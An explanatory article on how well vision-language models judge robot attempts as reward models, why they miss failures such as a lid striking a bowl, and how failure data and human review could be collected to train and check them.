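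The three models were right on 72% to 77% of pairs when the task was to pick up and place an object. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. On tasks that required a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was 52% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two videos illustrate the problem. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid struck the bowl, but all three models still gave the attempt a high reward. In the other, a robot spilled nuts outside a plate while pouring, and two of the models kept raising its reward. Both robots appeared to be getting closer to the goal, and training on successful demonstrations teaches a model to reward that.

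Inconsistency in the human scores may explain some of the drop on harder tasks. An evaluator can score two poor attempts at using a tool a few points apart for reasons that another evaluator would not share, and the study does not report how often two people would rank the same runs the same way. In R2S-Eval's simulated tasks, any two of the three annotators agreed on about 86% of pairs on average, so even a very good judge may not reach 100%.

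Tian and colleagues then added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions helped little or not at all. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks but did little for the hardest. For those, the researchers also included a reward for each moment of a failed run, to show where the reward should drop. To produce these rewards, they had GVL generate ten versions for a pair of runs and kept one that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. This raised accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

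The written descriptions summarized evaluators' comments on the same tasks the model then judged. The experiment therefore shows that feedback about a known task helps, but not that a large, general collection of failures would help with new tasks. Robometer's results support the broader claim, because adding failures improved its rankings on unfamiliar robots and scenes. But real failures are scarce in its own data. Sources that mix successful and failed attempts make up about 13% of the collection, and nearly three quarters of those recordings come from simulation.

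### Would more failure data solve the problem?

General-purpose models have trained on plenty of accidents from the internet, but this may not teach them to recognize a robot's bad attempt. Tian and colleagues argue that such footage rarely shows a robot and does not come with human judgements of which robot behaviour deserves a penalty. Their experiment supports this, since GVL missed failures until it was given examples.

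A more serious objection is that cameras miss information a judge needs, such as force, sound and touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people could judge the runs without those signals. That reply is convincing for a lid hitting a bowl, which is visible on video, but less so for the experiment as a whole, because RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves and may have heard or seen things the cameras missed. If crushed peaches look whole on video, more recordings of them won't teach a video model to detect the damage.

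An automated judge could instead leave cases to a person when its confidence is low. But a model trained only on successes may also give failures high confidence, and without examples of failure nobody can measure how often it wrongly approves one. Engineers can also write explicit rules for a computer to check, such as "the lid must not touch the bowl". These rules need no failure data, but someone has to think of each one and find a way to measure whether it is met.

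### Collecting failures safely

The safest source of failure examples is failures that have already happened. Robots fail during development, testing and ordinary work, but many teams discard the recordings. Tian and colleagues urge laboratories and companies with large fleets to save and share them. Companies have reason to refuse because the recordings may show customers' homes or expose weaknesses in a product. An agreed format that removes faces and private details would address only some of these concerns.

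Researchers can also stage failures. SRT-H's operators deliberately missed grasps on pig organs, and researchers in a kitchen laboratory can use cheap plates behind a screen. The people who do this need experience with the particular robot and a way to stop it, so remote crowd workers are poorly suited to the job. Nobody should stage a failure that could injure a person. For a feeding robot, researchers could instead use a dummy head with force sensors and record what happens when the spoon goes too far.

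Simulation can produce failures safely. Liang and colleagues made some of their failures by adding random noise to the movements in successful simulated demonstrations. This takes little effort, but random noise differs from the mistakes of a policy that reaches directly for the wrong object. Simulators also reproduce soft materials and contact poorly, and video generators can create events that no real robot could cause. Tian and colleagues therefore see synthetic failures as an addition to real ones, and suggest using real failures to improve the simulator.

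Labelling the recordings is physically safe, so a company can divide the work by difficulty. Crowd annotators can mark when a glass falls. A therapist should decide whether a spoon came close enough to choke someone, and a surgeon should decide whether a pull on tissue was dangerous. The company must also clearly mark failed runs so that no policy learns to imitate them.

### What people still have to supply

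Any company that uses an automated judge needs human labels to check it, and it cannot use the same labels to train the judge. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, the agreement rate measured on 400 comparisons will usually be within four percentage points of the true rate. Watching 400 comparisons at a minute each takes less than seven hours.

Testing whether a judge catches danger takes many more robot runs. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous runs, a company needs recordings of about 300 such runs, and the judge must catch every one. If danger arises once in 1,000 two-minute runs, finding 300 examples takes about 10,000 robot-hours. Staged and archived failures could reduce that time if they resemble the failures the robot will encounter at work.

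People should also check some of the judge's ordinary decisions. Suppose a company uses the judge to label 10,000 pairs and pays someone to review 1,000 of them. If the reviewer sees only the pairs the judge labeled with low confidence, its high-confidence mistakes will remain, including errors like the high reward for the lid that hit the bowl. The company could divide the review between low-confidence pairs and pairs picked at random from the full set. The random pairs would give an estimate of the overall error rate.

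Studies so far have mostly measured how often automated judges agree with people who work in robotics. Automated judges agreed with RoboArena's evaluators 52% to 77% of the time, and a classifier trained on the FluidTest researchers' labels agreed with those researchers 83% of the time. These figures come from different tasks, so they cannot show which judge is better. Neither study measured agreement with people who do the robot's task for a living, so a hospital could not use either to estimate how often an automated judge would agree with its surgeons.

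Even an automated judge whose ratings matched surgeons' perfectly would need to learn what each user wants. RAPL needed 20 rankings to learn how one person wanted a robot to handle a cup, and PrefCLM's participants had to say they wanted a gentler path to the mouth. An automated judge can apply such a preference to thousands of recordings, but the person being fed has to express it first, and may change their mind after a week of using the robot.
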